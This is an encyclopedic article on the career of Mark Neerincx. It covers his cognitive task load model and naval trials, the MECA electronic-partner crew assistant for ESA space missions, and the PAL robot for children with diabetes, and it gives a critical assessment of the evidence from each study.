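# Mark Neerincx: career and work at TNO and Delft University of Technology

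## Training and research on mental workload at TNO

Mark Neerincx is a Dutch researcher in human-computer interaction who studies how people and automated systems can share demanding work. TNO's staff profile, *Mark Neerincx*, lists him as principal scientist at TNO and professor of human-centered computing at Delft University of Technology. He is known for cognitive task load, a model of mental workload, and for later work on "ePartners", software or robots that support a person or a team. His author page in the TU Delft repository, *M.A. Neerincx*, lists 203 records.

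TNO is the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, which works for government, the armed forces and industry. Its human factors researchers work in Soesterberg, in the province of Utrecht, at an institute that has changed its name several times. In the 1960s it was called the TNO Institute for Perception, the name given in Academia Europaea's *John A. Michon* for the Dutch psychologist's early employer. On 1 February 1994 it became TNO Technische Menskunde, or the TNO Human Factors Research Institute in English. Merkelbach and Schraagen (1994) compared methods there for describing the mental side of a job in *A framework for the analysis of cognitive tasks*. Neerincx was then finishing a doctorate on the same problem.

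This work belongs to cognitive ergonomics, which OSHwiki, the European workplace-safety encyclopedia, defines as making interaction between people and systems compatible with human mental abilities and limits, particularly at work. In practice, this means designing screens, alarms and jobs around what people can perceive, remember and decide in the time they have.

Neither Neerincx's TNO profile nor the older TU Delft page, *Prof. Dr. Mark Neerincx*, gives his first degree, his doctoral supervisors or the date he joined TNO. The University of Amsterdam's repository dates the award of his 141-page thesis, *Harmonizing Tasks to Human Knowledge and Capacities* (1995), to 18 May 1995. The University of Groningen's repository also holds the thesis, under a Groningen cover page. It is unclear from these entries which university awarded the degree, since a university can list a researcher's thesis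 without having awarded it. Amsterdam also lists two of his publications under its Psychology Research Institute: a Dutch article, *Het werk van computergebruikers afstemmen op hun kennis en capaciteiten* (Neerincx, 1994), and a journal paper, *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Neerincx and Griffioen, 1996). These suggest that he held a post in Amsterdam around the time of his doctorate. By 2003 he was publishing from TNO Human Factors in Soesterberg.

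### Fitting the task to the person

Many task analysis techniques broke a job down into the abilities it required, so that employers could select and train people for them. In *Harmonizing tasks to human knowledge and capacities*, Neerincx (1995) instead changed the task to suit the person, an approach he called "possibly complementary". He held that training alone cannot produce the best performance. He also thought that computer users want to get on with their work and will hardly spend time on a manual or a course, even when they need one to finish. Carroll and Rosson had named this the production paradox in 1987.

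His studies of two computer-aided design programs, from 1990 and 1992, supplied an example. A user who wanted a curve touching two intersecting lines had to draw a circle, move it and remove part of it, rather than draw the curve directly. Training can teach people this workaround, but a program built around the user's goals would not need it.

To describe what makes a task mentally heavy, Neerincx turned to Jens Rasmussen, who had studied operators of industrial plants and divided their behaviour into three levels:

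- Skill-based behaviour is automatic, like the typing of a practised typist.
- Rule-based behaviour starts when someone recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule of the form "if this state, then that action". Experienced users of a text editor cut and paste this way.
- Knowledge-based behaviour comes into play when no stored rule fits. The person reasons from a mental model, sets a goal, tries something and checks the result, as in diagnosing a rare fault in a plant.

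Practice moves work down these levels, and the higher levels take more attention and working memory. Neerincx concluded from this that mental load is high when a task is complex and the person has little experience of it. Drawing on the psychologist James Reason, he added that even experts begin to perform like novices once they run out of rules for a new situation.

He found other accounts less useful for complex work. Christopher Wickens's theory of multiple resources explains why two spoken messages interfere more than a spoken and a written one, but it does not cover switching between tasks or confusing them. GOMS, a technique that breaks computer work into goals, operators, methods and selection rules, predicts how long simple, well-practised tasks take. In one study it correctly forecast that telephone operators would be 3% slower on a new workstation, a loss of almost $2 million a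 year. Neerincx doubted that GOMS could handle complex, real-world tasks, but he thought it described well how people store procedures. He used it to design a help function that gave users the procedure for their current situation, and he returned to this idea in his work on ships.

Neerincx and Griffioen turned this qualitative statement about load into a procedure for assessing and redesigning jobs, and applied it to railway traffic control. They examined four aspects of load: the number of actions in a period, the ratio of knowledge-based to rule-based actions, long uninterrupted actions, and momentary overload. The analyst first builds a hierarchical model of the tasks, then places the actions on a time line to assess the load, and finally adjusts the task model where necessary. The railway study produced a provisional load standard for traffic controllers.

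### The cognitive task load model

Around 2000 Neerincx and his colleagues reformulated the account as three factors, which Neerincx (2003) described in *Cognitive task load analysis*, written for a handbook on task design. The first, time occupied, is the percentage of the available time in which a person is busy; a common rule of thumb is that it should not exceed 70 to 80 percent. The second, the level of information processing, is the percentage of actions that are knowledge-based in Rasmussen's sense. The third is the number of task-set switches. A task set consists of a task's goal, the knowledge and mental resources it needs, and the objects it concerns. An operator who turns from a fire to a failed engine has to switch all of these.

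An analyst treats the model's three factors as the axes of a cube, places an activity in the cube and checks whether it falls in one of four problem regions. The model has no formula that adds the factors into a single score.

| Time occupied | Level of processing | Task-set switches | Predicted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Underload |
| High | Low | Low | Loss of vigilance |
| High | Any | High | Cognitive lock-up |
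| High | High | High | Overload |

Duration also matters, because underload occurs only after a period of work, while overload can occur at any moment. People who must watch a process without acting can start to miss things after about ten minutes. Cognitive lock-up is the tendency to stay with one task when another has become more urgent. Each region begins at a different point in different kinds of work, so researchers have to find the boundaries by experiment. The factors describe the demands of the task rather than how the operator feels, and they affect one another, since difficult thinking and frequent switching both take time.

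In one of the scenarios Neerincx uses to illustrate the model, a ship is sailing to Hamburg with two operators on the bridge. At 21:54 a short circuit sets fire to a cooling pump in the engine room, but no sensor registers the short circuit. The smoke detector sets off a fire alarm at 22:03. At 22:06 a second alarm indicates that the engine is too hot, and at 22:08 the engine shuts down.

Within five minutes, an operator has two task sets to manage. Fighting the fire is largely rule-based work that follows a known procedure: alerting the crew, closing the section, planning a route, closing the doors, extinguishing the fire and removing the smoke. The shutdown requires knowledge-based work, since the operator can diagnose it only by seeing that the separate alarms have one cause. If the operator tries to do both, time occupied, processing level and switches all rise, and the model predicts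 overload. An operator who stays with the fire and ignores the engine shows lock-up. On a quiet night with almost nothing to do, all three factors would be low, and after a while the risk would be underload.

Neerincx matched support functions to these demands. An information handler groups raw alarms into a few categories. A scheduler ranks the emergencies so that the operator can see when another task has become more urgent. A rule provider, developed from the help function in the thesis, shows the procedure for the specific fire and room. It also tracks completed steps so that the operator can leave a task and return to it. A diagnosis guide suggests links between alarms, in this example that the fire and the shutdown share a cause. The developers postponed the guide because the technology was demanding and they had no evidence yet that it worked.

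In a test with 57 cadets of the Royal Netherlands Navy, the support functions substantially improved the cadets' performance, especially at high load. The cadets did not blindly follow wrong advice, and their grasp of the situation did not suffer. However, cadets are still learning their procedures, so they may gain more from seeing them on a screen than an experienced crew would.

### Trials on frigates and an icebreaker

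The navy took part because it planned ships on which fewer people would supervise more automation. Neerincx and his colleagues first applied the method on paper, to the monitoring and control system of the future Air Defence and Command Frigate. They sketched about 40 scenarios and chose two for close analysis, a galley fire in harbour with a small crew on board and severe damage in wartime. Navy experts estimated the shortest and longest time each action would take. Based on these estimates, dealing with the galley fire would take 18 to 56 minutes and dealing with the war damage would take 25 to 72 minutes.

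The problem with the design was how often crew members had to switch between task sets. An analysis of time occupied alone would have missed this, because they were busy between 8 and 70 percent of the time. In the fast version of the war scenario, one manager switched task sets 54 times an hour, or every 67 seconds. During one five-minute stretch, an operator switched every 20 seconds, almost always to a knowledge-based action, and interacted with the system 19 times. Others were waiting for that operator's results, so a delay there would have held up the whole crew. Neerincx recommended an interface that makes switching easier and keeps track of tasks in the background. But development of the system had already begun, and he conceded that it was difficult to use these findings in it.

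These figures were estimates for a ship not yet in service. Measurements on people came from a full-scale simulator and later from the frigates. Marc Grootjen, who had moved between the navy, TNO and Delft, presented both sets of measurements in the Delft lecture *System Design & Cognitive Task Load* (TNO, 2009). In the simulator, eight scenarios designed to be high or low on each factor largely produced the loads the method had predicted.

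The shipboard study began at the end of 2005 on three frigates. Noldus' *TNO & Royal Netherlands Navy*, an account by the company whose software the researchers used, describes the set-up in the control centre. Cameras filmed an operator and a manager, both of whom wore heart-rate monitors, and an eye tracker recorded the operator's blinks and pupils. After each scenario the two watched the video of their own work and rated its complexity and their effort for every minute on a five-point scale. The researchers had designed one scenario to be optimal, one typical and one extreme, and TNO gives these averages:

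| Scenario | Time occupied | Task-set switches per minute | Level of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 48% | 1.57 | 1.62 |
| Typical | 84% | 0.78 | 2.75 |
| Extreme | 79% | 2.14 | 2.93 |

The scenarios differed significantly on all three factors (p < .0001), with the highs and lows where the designers had intended them. The typical scenario kept people slightly busier than the extreme one, so time occupied alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The switches distinguished them, which is good evidence for measuring more than busyness. The results are weaker evidence that the model predicts failure, because the researchers had built the scenarios to differ on these factors. The reported statistics are also consistent with a small sample of perhaps fifteen people.

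The lecture also compared manual, semi-automatic and fully automatic support. The effect of automation on experts' ratings of performance depended on the scenario (p = .025), so the right amount of help seems to vary with the load. ADIOS, an interface based on this idea, estimates an operator's load in real time and switches between manual work, advice and automatic action. About 60 people took part in an ADIOS experiment with maritime scenarios in Rotterdam. Grootjen concluded that the team could map regions of poor performance and high effort and use them to adapt the support, and he named situation awareness and trust as the important issues. The naval research in these years produced three papers: *Cognitive task load in a naval ship control centre* (Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman, 2006), *Measuring cognitive task load on a naval ship* (Grootjen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2007) and *Modeling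 the cognitive task load and performance of naval operators* (Neerincx, Kennedie and colleagues, 2009).

Meanwhile, TNO also tested the support functions on a civilian ship. ATOMOS IV was a European project to fit modern control systems to existing vessels; CORDIS's *Advanced Technology to optimise Maritime operational Safety* lists a Danish coordinator and eleven other participants. The trial ship was the Frej, a Swedish icebreaker from the 1970s that worked out of Luleå in winter. According to Marine Link's *The Automated Ship* (2003), the bridge was large enough for engineers to install the new cockpit on the port side and keep the existing controls, so that the two could be compared over a full icebreaking season. Van Breda and van Veen (2005), in *Atomos IV*, report that TNO spent eight years in the consortium, tested the four support functions in a laboratory and then ran comparative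 trials in the Gulf of Bothnia. Their abstract gives no results, so the cadet test is the firmer evidence for the support functions.

TNO also used the method beyond ships, building it into a tool for assessing assembly lines and applying it to find bottlenecks in the planned control room of the Westerschelde tunnel, a six-kilometre road tunnel. As of 2003, however, most people applying the method had helped develop it, and Neerincx acknowledged that experience of its usability was limited.

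He also noted that the model covered only the demands of the task, and that a project was under way to relate those demands to operators' thoughts and emotions. He later coordinated two national projects on stress, "Better decision-making under high pressure" and "Resilience and vulnerability after stress", both in the safety part of the Dutch FES Brain and Cognition programme. TU Delft counts them as part of his research on security and emergency work, which aimed to help teams share an understanding of the situation, spread the workload and cope with stress.

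## Design methods in Delft and crew support for space missions, 2005 to 2015

While the naval trials were under way, Neerincx also worked at Delft University of Technology. The university's repository lists him there as co-author, with his TNO colleague Jasper Lindenberg, of *Situated cognitive engineering for complex task environments* (Neerincx and Lindenberg, 2005). It is unclear when he became a professor. His TU Delft and TNO profiles give no date for the appointment and no earlier name for his chair.

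In these years Neerincx was affiliated with Delft's Department of Mediamatics, in the faculty that includes computer science. ISPR's *Job*, a vacancy notice with a closing date of 1 March 2010, describes the department's Man-Machine Interaction group as having nine faculty members, four postdoctoral researchers and 17 PhD students. The group combined artificial intelligence with cognitive engineering, the design of systems around how people think. Its members included Catholijn Jonker, a computer scientist who works on automated negotiation and on trust between software agents, and Willem-Paul Brinkman, who later worked with Neerincx on a simulated Mars mission.

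TU Delft's *Current Group Members* now lists Jonker, Brinkman and Neerincx in the Interactive Intelligence group, which appears to be the same group under a newer name. The repository uses that name even for the 2005 paper, so its records do not show when the name changed. Neerincx says in the lecture *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of Human-Agent Partnerships* that the group's mission is to "understand and engineer human-agent collaboration", where an agent is software or a robot that can act on its own. Electronic partners, his own subject, are one of the group's four research themes.

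### Support on board space stations

Neerincx and Lindenberg (2008) set out situated cognitive engineering again in a book chapter with the same title as their 2005 paper, using naval ships and space stations as their cases. Existing methods already had designers specify a system, test it with users and refine it. In *Situated cognitive engineering for crew support in space*, Neerincx (2010) explains that he also wanted designers to study people and machines together, because machines were starting to adapt to people while people adapted to them. He also wanted designers to turn general theories of attention, emotion or decision-making into functions for a particular place and job, which is why the method is called "situated".

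The experiments on board space stations come from research institutes around the world, and each has its own equipment and procedures. Within a development team, one group wrote the procedures and another designed the displays, and the two often did not fit together. Astronauts needed long training and still worked less well than they could have.

With funding from the European Space Agency (ESA), Neerincx and his colleagues built SUITE, a toolkit for designers that included an electronic handbook, and SCOPE, software that puts procedures, controls and help in one interface. SCOPE has a diagnosis guide, the function that the developers of the ship system had postponed. The guide works with the astronaut to find a fault, requesting measurements that the sensors can't provide. It can choose each request by weighing the effort of the measurement against the information it would add. After each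 answer it recalculates which faults are likely, and it suggests a repair once a diagnosis is probable enough.

In the first test, 45 students of physics and chemistry used a prototype for running experiments. Procedures and navigation aids inside the interface made their work substantially more efficient. Students with the navigation aids worked faster but at first completed the tasks less well. They improved with practice, while students without the aids did not. A later version controlled a device that continuously measures blood pressure and heart activity. Astronauts went through this version with the designers, and ten other people took a usability test. Neerincx (2009) reported in his lecture slides on SCOPE, *situated Cognitive Engineering*, that users judged 38 of 41 usability statements positively and none negatively. The European space standards organisation put the team's design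 process into its standard for human factors engineering.

### Specifying a crew assistant for Mars

A crew on Mars would need more than well-presented procedures, because radio signals take too long for mission control to help in an emergency. Neerincx led the Mission Execution Crew Assistant (MECA) study for ESA, which examined what software should do in mission control's place. His partners were Science & Technology BV in Delft, OK-Systems in Spain and the space company EADS Astrium in Germany. Mikael Wolff oversaw the work at ESA, and Lindenberg and Nanja Smets worked on it at TNO.

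The central idea was the ePartner, a personal electronic partner for each astronaut, connected to those of the rest of the crew. According to the 2009 slides, it would store lasting traits such as personality, a baseline such as normal heart rate, and the astronaut's current heart rate, tasks and location. From these it would estimate cognitive task load, emotional state, fitness and involvement in the team. If it detected panic, for instance, it could reschedule tasks, alert a colleague, filter information or automate more of the work. Neerincx used HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to introduce the idea and the problem of trusting such a system in isolation. He noted that both the human and the electronic partner can fail, so each should be able to correct the other.

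Neerincx, Lindenberg and colleagues, in *The Mission Execution Crew Assistant*, a 2008 conference paper, describe how they turned this idea into requirements. They began by analysing three things:

- **Operations.** The team studied lessons from earlier missions and plans for future ones. Even fit, well-trained and motivated astronauts can perform worse when perception and thinking suffer or when emotional and social problems arise. A separate analysis of the Mars base as a whole showed that the draft requirements covered the technology in enough detail but had too little on everyday living.
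- **Human factors.** A literature review produced nine issues, among them cognitive task load, trust and situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on.
- **Technology.** The team assumed that devices on a future base would share data automatically. MECA still had to be useful when that network failed.

From this they derived seven core functions: health management, diagnosis, prognosis and prediction, collaboration, resource management, planning, and sense-making. For each function the designers wrote claims, which are testable statements about its good or bad effects. MECA's claims concerned effectiveness and efficiency, satisfaction, ease of learning, situation awareness, trust, and emotion.

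Scenarios and use cases connect these parts. A scenario is a story about particular people in particular circumstances, while a use case describes the same behaviour in a fixed format. Every use case must refer to at least one requirement and one claim, and every requirement and claim must appear in at least one use case. This makes unjustified functions easy to spot.

In the main MECA scenario, Benny and Brenda are collecting rocks on Mars when the heater in Benny's spacesuit fails. Benny and his ePartner diagnose the fault, and Brenda checks his suit for ice. The software predicts hypothermia and calls for help. Herman, in the living quarters, selects a rover with MECA's help and prepares to receive the patient. Benny faints sooner than predicted, so Brenda has to find a way to get him onto the rover.

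The use case for this emergency is "Hypothermic astronaut". It starts with an astronaut outside who is too cold and ends with that astronaut under treatment in the medical facility. One of its requirements, RG1015, is that MECA shall improve the crew's ability to perceive their surroundings, including the state of equipment and of crew members, in enough detail to keep them safe and the mission on course. The designers also marked events in the scenario with the effects they expected:

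| Event | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| The heater fails | Situation awareness rises, emotion falls |
| Benny and MECA diagnose the fault | Effectiveness, efficiency and ease of learning rise |
| MECA predicts hypothermia and calls for help | Situation awareness and satisfaction rise |
| Benny faints earlier than predicted | Trust falls |

Testers can use the last row to study what happens after the software makes a mistake. The requirement is much harder to test because "enough detail" is vague until someone specifies which readings the crew needs. Neerincx and colleagues acknowledged that their requirements were still fairly abstract and expected to refine them later.

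### Testing the assistant in a virtual world

Eight ESA experts reviewed the requirements for consistency, clarity and completeness, and the team recorded which comment had led to each addition. Four ESA experts then reviewed the design. Next, four engineers spent about three hours going through the heater scenario with storyboards. The engineers wanted MECA to offer alternatives and to show the confidence level of each suggestion. They were reluctant to accept a system that monitors an astronaut's mental load and emotions, and doubted that it would help.

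For the main test, the team projected a Martian landscape from a computer game onto the walls and gave participants a mobile device. Most of MECA's functions did not exist yet, so an experimenter followed a strict protocol to produce its responses behind the scenes, a method known as a Wizard of Oz test. Eleven people played the parts in the scenario. Eight found MECA pleasant to work with and six found the support sufficient. Most of those who disagreed wanted a single overview page.

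Astronauts were too busy with the International Space Station to take part, so the team turned to submarine operators, who also spend months in a confined space and depend on technology to stay alive. The operators were very positive but thought MECA was too rigid and should leave people more freedom in how they worked. They also wanted help with emotional reactions. The text of the paper does not give the number of operators, but the total of 15 participants in the abstract would mean there were four.

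Neerincx and colleagues concluded that the evaluations confirmed all their claims, but the evidence they report supports a narrower conclusion. It consists mainly of opinions, without task times or a comparison with a crew working without MECA. A person played the part of the software, so the test could show whether people understood and wanted this kind of help, but not whether a computer can recognise hypothermia or panic. The participants in the virtual world were very positive about the monitoring of load and emotion that the engineers had disliked. The team suggested that this might be because none of these participants was a real astronaut, and decided to keep the function and investigate the objections.

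The tests did improve the specification, which was their main purpose. The first review had left 142 requirements. Later reviews and tests refined 38 of these and added 25, for a total of 167. Neerincx later emphasised that MECA prototypes were "only" tools for refining requirements, not early versions of the final system.

In *Game-Based Evaluation of Personalized Support for Astronauts in Long Duration Missions*, Smets, Abbing and colleagues examined whether a virtual world makes such tests more informative. Twenty-five volunteers with an average age of 23 played Brenda in a version set on the Moon, where Benny's suit overheats. Thirteen knelt in front of two large projections, wore a helmet that blocked their side vision, and heard breathing and heartbeats. The other twelve sat at a desk and saw the story as drawings.

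Participants in the virtual world felt more physically present, remembered events and locations better and reported more mental effort than the group at the desk. Their average arousal was 5.73 on a nine-point scale, against 4.41 for the desk group. They were significantly faster on only one of four timed tasks, looking up how to treat Benny. Smets and colleagues suggested that this was because they saw him as someone who needed help, which is plausible but rests on a single result. The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction, knowledge gained from the device, or the amount or quality of their feedback on the software.

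### Isolated crews and a broken rover

The team could also learn little about living with an ePartner for months from a half-hour emergency in a game, so they turned to Mars500, a series of simulated missions at the Institute for Biomedical Problems in Moscow. The team first took part in a 105-day study in 2009, where the crew liked a lunar lander game so much that they played it in their free time. In June 2010, six men entered the sealed facility for 520 days, roughly the length of a return trip to Mars. ESA's *Mars500 gaming helps develop electronic helpers for deep space crews* (2010) describes the set-up. Every two weeks, three crew members at a time spent half an hour on games and on a training program in which they took turns as teacher. The researchers logged their play and messages, filmed their faces and asked about their emotions.

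Smets, Cohen and colleagues (2012), among them Neerincx and Brinkman, reported the results in *Improving crew support methods in human-machine teams for long-duration missions*. The crew found the functions useful in general, but the content, usability, attractiveness and fit to each person needed work. The necessary improvements are described as "major" in one version of the abstract and "particular" in the other. Restricting the games to control what players did had reduced the players' motivation, and the lack of a common language made the study harder. Chat messages were a promising source of data on emotions and group cohesion.

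The two groups of three also differed consistently in how readily they expressed changes in emotion. This matters for an ePartner that estimates emotional state, because someone who expresses no change may be calm or just reserved. The study had only six participants, from different cultures, so it could not separate the effects of culture, personality and group. It was a good test of whether people keep using such software, but the crew faced none of the physical danger of a real mission.

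The team also planned tests at Concordia, a research station in Antarctica. ESA later mentioned MECA experiments there, though without results.

Around 2015 the team tested a newer prototype, MECA-HEART, with a real vehicle at ESA's technical centre in Noordwijk. ESA's *Simulated Mars rover failure puts astronaut ePartners to test* describes four sessions over two days. One participant played Albert, an astronaut driving a rover to the site of a storage tent, and another played Hannah, the commander at the base. A wheel on the rover then jammed, which would drain the battery faster. The crew could change the battery, try to repair the wheel or put the tent closer to the base, where it would be less useful.

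The software ran on a tablet and used rules that link physical parts to tasks, functions and finally the purpose of the mission, so it could identify a jammed wheel as a risk to the whole mission. In some sessions the crew used an active ePartner, which warned them, suggested alternatives and could caution them that they might be stressed or overworked. In others they used a passive version. The software had no connection to the rover, so engineers again stood in for missing functions by carrying out the astronauts' commands.

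In a separate blog post, ESA describes the trial as a comparison with and without ePartner support. If the passive version still gave access to checklists and mission data, the trial measured the value of unprompted advice, not of the whole software. All four participants worked for ESA, and one was the astronaut Léopold Eyharts, who had flown to Mir and the International Space Station. Neither account gives the outcome, and the team had not yet presented its results when ESA wrote the post. With four people, even a clear difference between the versions could have come from individual skill or practice with the scenario. The trial was better suited to testing whether the advice arrived at a useful moment when a real machine had broken down.

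### From situated to socio-cognitive engineering

Neerincx and colleagues also used the method to design software that helps naval command centres handle radar tracks, and found that some of the theory from the space work applied directly. *Expert Tools to Support Crew Autonomous Operations in Complex Human Spacecraft* (2010) describes an ESA study that used the method to design decision support for crews working without help from the ground. Frederic Reiter of the Belgian company Space Applications Services co-wrote the paper, but Wolff did too, so the study was not an entirely independent trial of the method.

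MECA's claims covered performance, knowledge and feelings, but none addressed privacy, even though the engineers had objected to the monitoring of emotions. The Delft group took up the subject in a four-page paper, *Ethical values in situated cognitive engineering* (De Greef, Neerincx and colleagues, 2012). The co-authors included Jeroen van den Hoven, from Delft's ethics and philosophy of technology section, and Jonker.

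The later form of the method is called socio-cognitive engineering, and TU Delft's *Socio-Cognitive Engineering* traces its origin to MECA. The method keeps the analysis, claims and repeated testing. Designers now also identify the people a system affects, including those who never use it, and write "value stories" that connect a function to something a person considers important, such as autonomy, health or privacy. In one of Neerincx's examples, a child with diabetes wants to learn to check blood glucose with a robot playfellow, in order to become more independent. Designers also record the alternatives and trade-offs behind each decision so that later teams can reuse or challenge the reasoning.

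## Robots for patients and rescue teams, 2010 to 2019

TNO was involved in four European Union robot projects in the 2010s. ALIZ-E and PAL developed robots for children with diabetes, and NIFTi and TRADR developed robots for rescue teams. Neerincx's example of a child who learns to check blood glucose with a robot playmate comes from PAL.

ALIZ-E and NIFTi both began in 2010. NIFTi's *Description of Work* (2009), the plan attached to its grant, lists Neerincx as professor of man-machine interaction in Delft and head of TNO's Intelligent Interface group, so he held the chair by October 2009. The plan set aside 12% of a full-time post for his work on NIFTi and 7% for ALIZ-E. His TNO colleague Rosemarijn Looije, whose master's thesis was about a robot that persuades chronically ill people to keep to their treatment, had 24% and 27%. These shares suggest that Neerincx mainly guided the research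 while others did most of the daily work.

### From ALIZ-E to PAL

Children with type 1 diabetes have to measure their blood glucose at least four times a day, count carbohydrates and work out how much insulin they need. Parents often do this well, so many children reach puberty without having learned it themselves. Hormones then make glucose harder to control, and teenagers begin to resist advice. In *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management*, Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason for teaching children these skills earlier.

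The University of Plymouth led ALIZ-E, which ran until 2014. *Adaptive Strategies for Sustainable Long-Term Social Interaction*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists TNO, DFKI, Imperial College London and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel among the partners. According to CORDIS's *From theory to practice*, the aim was a robot that could build on its earlier meetings with a child over a hospital stay of up to five days. The University of Plymouth reports dozens of studies with hundreds of children aged 7 to 11. In one, Looije, Neerincx and colleagues had children meet a robot for three one-hour hospital sessions about two weeks apart, and found positive effects on engagement and bonding.

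In 2011, Looije and Neerincx also published work with Janssen and van der Wal on a robot that played an arithmetic game with children. Neerincx summarises the results in the slides for his lecture on human-agent partnerships. Without adaptation, children reached an average level of 20, as the designers had intended. When the game adapted to each child, the average was 24.7, and the children settled at their own level over the sessions. The researchers then gave the children free time to see whether they would keep playing, and those with the adaptive robot played for longer. The slides do not give the number of children, so it is hard to judge how reliable the results are.

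PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle) ran for four years from March 2015. CORDIS describes its aim as helping children aged 7 to 14 with diabetes and their caregivers to share responsibility for the disease before adolescence. TNO led the project. *PAL System impact valorization and future perspectives* (Neerincx, Oleari and colleagues, 2019) lists the other partners as Delft, DFKI, Imperial College, the San Raffaele centre in Milan, two Dutch hospitals, the Dutch and Italian diabetes associations, and the companies Mixel and Produxi. Neerincx was the first author of that report and of the main scientific paper. Olivier Blanson Henkemans of TNO led the report on the final trial, and Joost Broekens of Delft worked on the robot's emotions, style and explanations.

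### How the PAL robot worked

Children met a NAO, a small humanoid robot, at the hospital or at a diabetes camp. At home they used a tablet app with an animated copy of it. Both versions used the same models and stored history, so children could continue at home what they had started with the robot.

The child, a parent and a nurse or doctor first chose an achievement together, such as being able to sleep over at a relative's house. To reach it, the child had to complete smaller goals, including knowing how to inject insulin and what to pack. The child completed each goal by doing tasks, such as watching a video on injections or answering a quiz question about the best place to inject. Children also earned coins, which they could spend on backgrounds, colours and dance moves for the avatar. In practice, hospital staff assigned so many tasks that children could not finish them all.

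The software stored events by who, what, when, where, why and how, with a trigger for mentioning them later. For instance, when a child logged in, the avatar could mention a goal that the child had almost reached. The robot also told children about itself in return for what they told it. Burger, Broekens and Neerincx tried this with 11 children at home for about two weeks. Children who disclosed more felt closer to the robot by the end, and those who felt closer used the system more. This is only weak evidence that sharing experiences keeps children interested, because the group was small and there was no way to tell which came first.

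Feedback either informed the child, for example by correcting an answer, or motivated them with praise or encouragement. Explanations gave the reason for a task, such as the hope that the child would learn basic facts about diabetes. Frank Kaptein, Broekens, Koen Hindriks and Neerincx tested these explanations with 19 children and 19 adults and found that adults preferred explanations based on goals more strongly than children did.

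The most delicate function was deciding what to pass on to parents and hospital staff. Each agreement in the software is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. It specifies who owes the information, who should receive it, what sets the rule off and whether people may change it. Neerincx gives three examples in his lecture:

| Event | Action | Can people change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Risky blood glucose | Inform parent and health care professional | No |
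| Normal blood glucose | Inform parent and health care professional | Yes |
| Negative emotion | Inform parent | Yes |

PAL puts safety ahead of a child's privacy only when there is a serious risk. If a child staying with a friend records a very low reading, the software must inform the parent and the hospital, even if the child would rather keep it quiet. If the reading is normal, the child may share it with PAL, but by default PAL may not pass it on without the child's agreement.

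The rule in the published paper differs slightly from the one in the slides. In the paper, a long-lasting negative feeling counts as a serious risk, like a dangerous glucose value, and PAL informs both the parent and the health care professional. In the slides, the rule mentions only "negative emotion" and people can adjust it. The two versions are compatible if the slide refers to passing moods, but a family would need to know which rule applied.

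*Design, ontology and evaluation of PAL prototype supporting shared child-caregiver responsibility* (Blanson Henkemans, Oleari and colleagues, 2019) describes a study with 39 children and 45 parents at an Italian camp. All the parents wanted to see glucose values, and the children agreed that sharing these was important. The children would share an overview of their feelings, such as an emoticon, but not what they wrote in their diaries. The designers therefore left diary entries, texts and pictures out of the parents' dashboard.

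Both rules depended on information that PAL did not always have. Children disliked keeping a diary and often skipped it, and Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues concluded that PAL needed better links with glucose meters and insulin devices. Recognising emotions was even harder. The Italian version of the software that classified children's messages labelled "OK", "ciao" and even random letters as positive. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues judged it unusable, though the Dutch version was fairly accurate. The CORDIS project summary mentions only that the emotion module outperformed existing technology.

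### The trial against usual care

The team built PAL in three rounds, each ending with a test in Dutch and Italian hospitals. In the second round, 35 children had the system for three to four months, and most stopped using the app after some weeks. Many had already taken part in the first round, and they found too little that was new. In response, the team added more games and rewards and restructured the goals.

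The third round was a randomised trial with 49 children at the Meander and Gelderse Vallei hospitals in the Netherlands and San Raffaele in Milan. The researchers had calculated that they needed 60, but a fourth hospital closed its children's diabetes clinic before the study began. For three months, 24 children used PAL while 25 received usual care. After the summer, children from both groups could use an improved version for another three months.

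| Outcome | Measurement | Result after the first three months |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes knowledge | Questionnaire | Larger gain with PAL (p = .05) |
| Self-care | Questionnaire on the child's own care | Larger gain with PAL (p = .01) |
| Diabetes-related quality of life | Questionnaires for child and parents | Effect on the children's score (p = .02) |
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the preceding months | Finger prick | No effect found |
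| Readings in the healthy range | Glucose meter | No effect found |

Self-care improved more in younger children than in older ones (p = .03). It was measured by questionnaire, so the gain may reflect greater confidence as well as better care. Neerincx calls this result "subjective" in his slides, as does CORDIS. The knowledge questionnaire is less open to this problem because its questions have right answers. However, the trial found no significant effect on parental stress or on how children and parents shared responsibility, which was the purpose of the project.

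There are several reasons to treat the positive results with caution. In the PAL group, 19 children had used an earlier version of PAL, compared with 9 in the waiting group. Chance would not usually produce so large a gap, and the children who already knew the system may have benefited more easily. The reported statistics have 30 degrees of freedom, which for two groups suggests that the analyses included about 32 of the 49 children. Onderzoek met mensen's *Effects of the use of the final PAL System release* (2018), the entry in the Dutch trial register, records that the researchers did not use masking, so everyone knew who had the robot. Children who have just spent three months with a robot may rate their lives more highly because of the attention.

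The register lists blood glucose and knowledge as the main outcomes, and self-care and quality of life as secondary ones. On the main outcomes, the trial had a borderline success in knowledge and no effect on glucose. The register entry dates from August 2018, but the team says the evaluation started in the spring, so the entry cannot show that the researchers chose these outcomes beforehand.

PAL may still affect glucose, because the trial was smaller than planned and three months is a short time for new knowledge to change habits and for those habits to change HbA1c. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues suggested that longer use might help. The second period could not be used to test this, because the waiting group then had access to PAL too, leaving no group that received only usual care.

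Neerincx's slides match the published reports on the number of children, hospitals and periods, but differ in two places. The slides have only a question mark next to "more healthy blood glucose levels", although the team reported finding no effect. An arrow also connects more use of PAL with more knowledge, but the team reported a correlation, and children who know more about diabetes may simply enjoy the quizzes more. In the paper, Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues go too far in answering "positively" to the question whether PAL improves diabetes control and well-being. The trial offers some evidence that PAL improves well-being, but not that it improves control of blood glucose.

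The children's interest lasted better than in the second round. Fourteen of the 24 children in the PAL group used it for both periods, and some of the others had joined too late to take part in the second period. After the project, the partners planned to reuse its framework for the games, its knowledge models and its methods for designing with children. In their report on these plans, Neerincx and colleagues acknowledged that convincing customers would be difficult because there were "no objective measures" of how much PAL helped.

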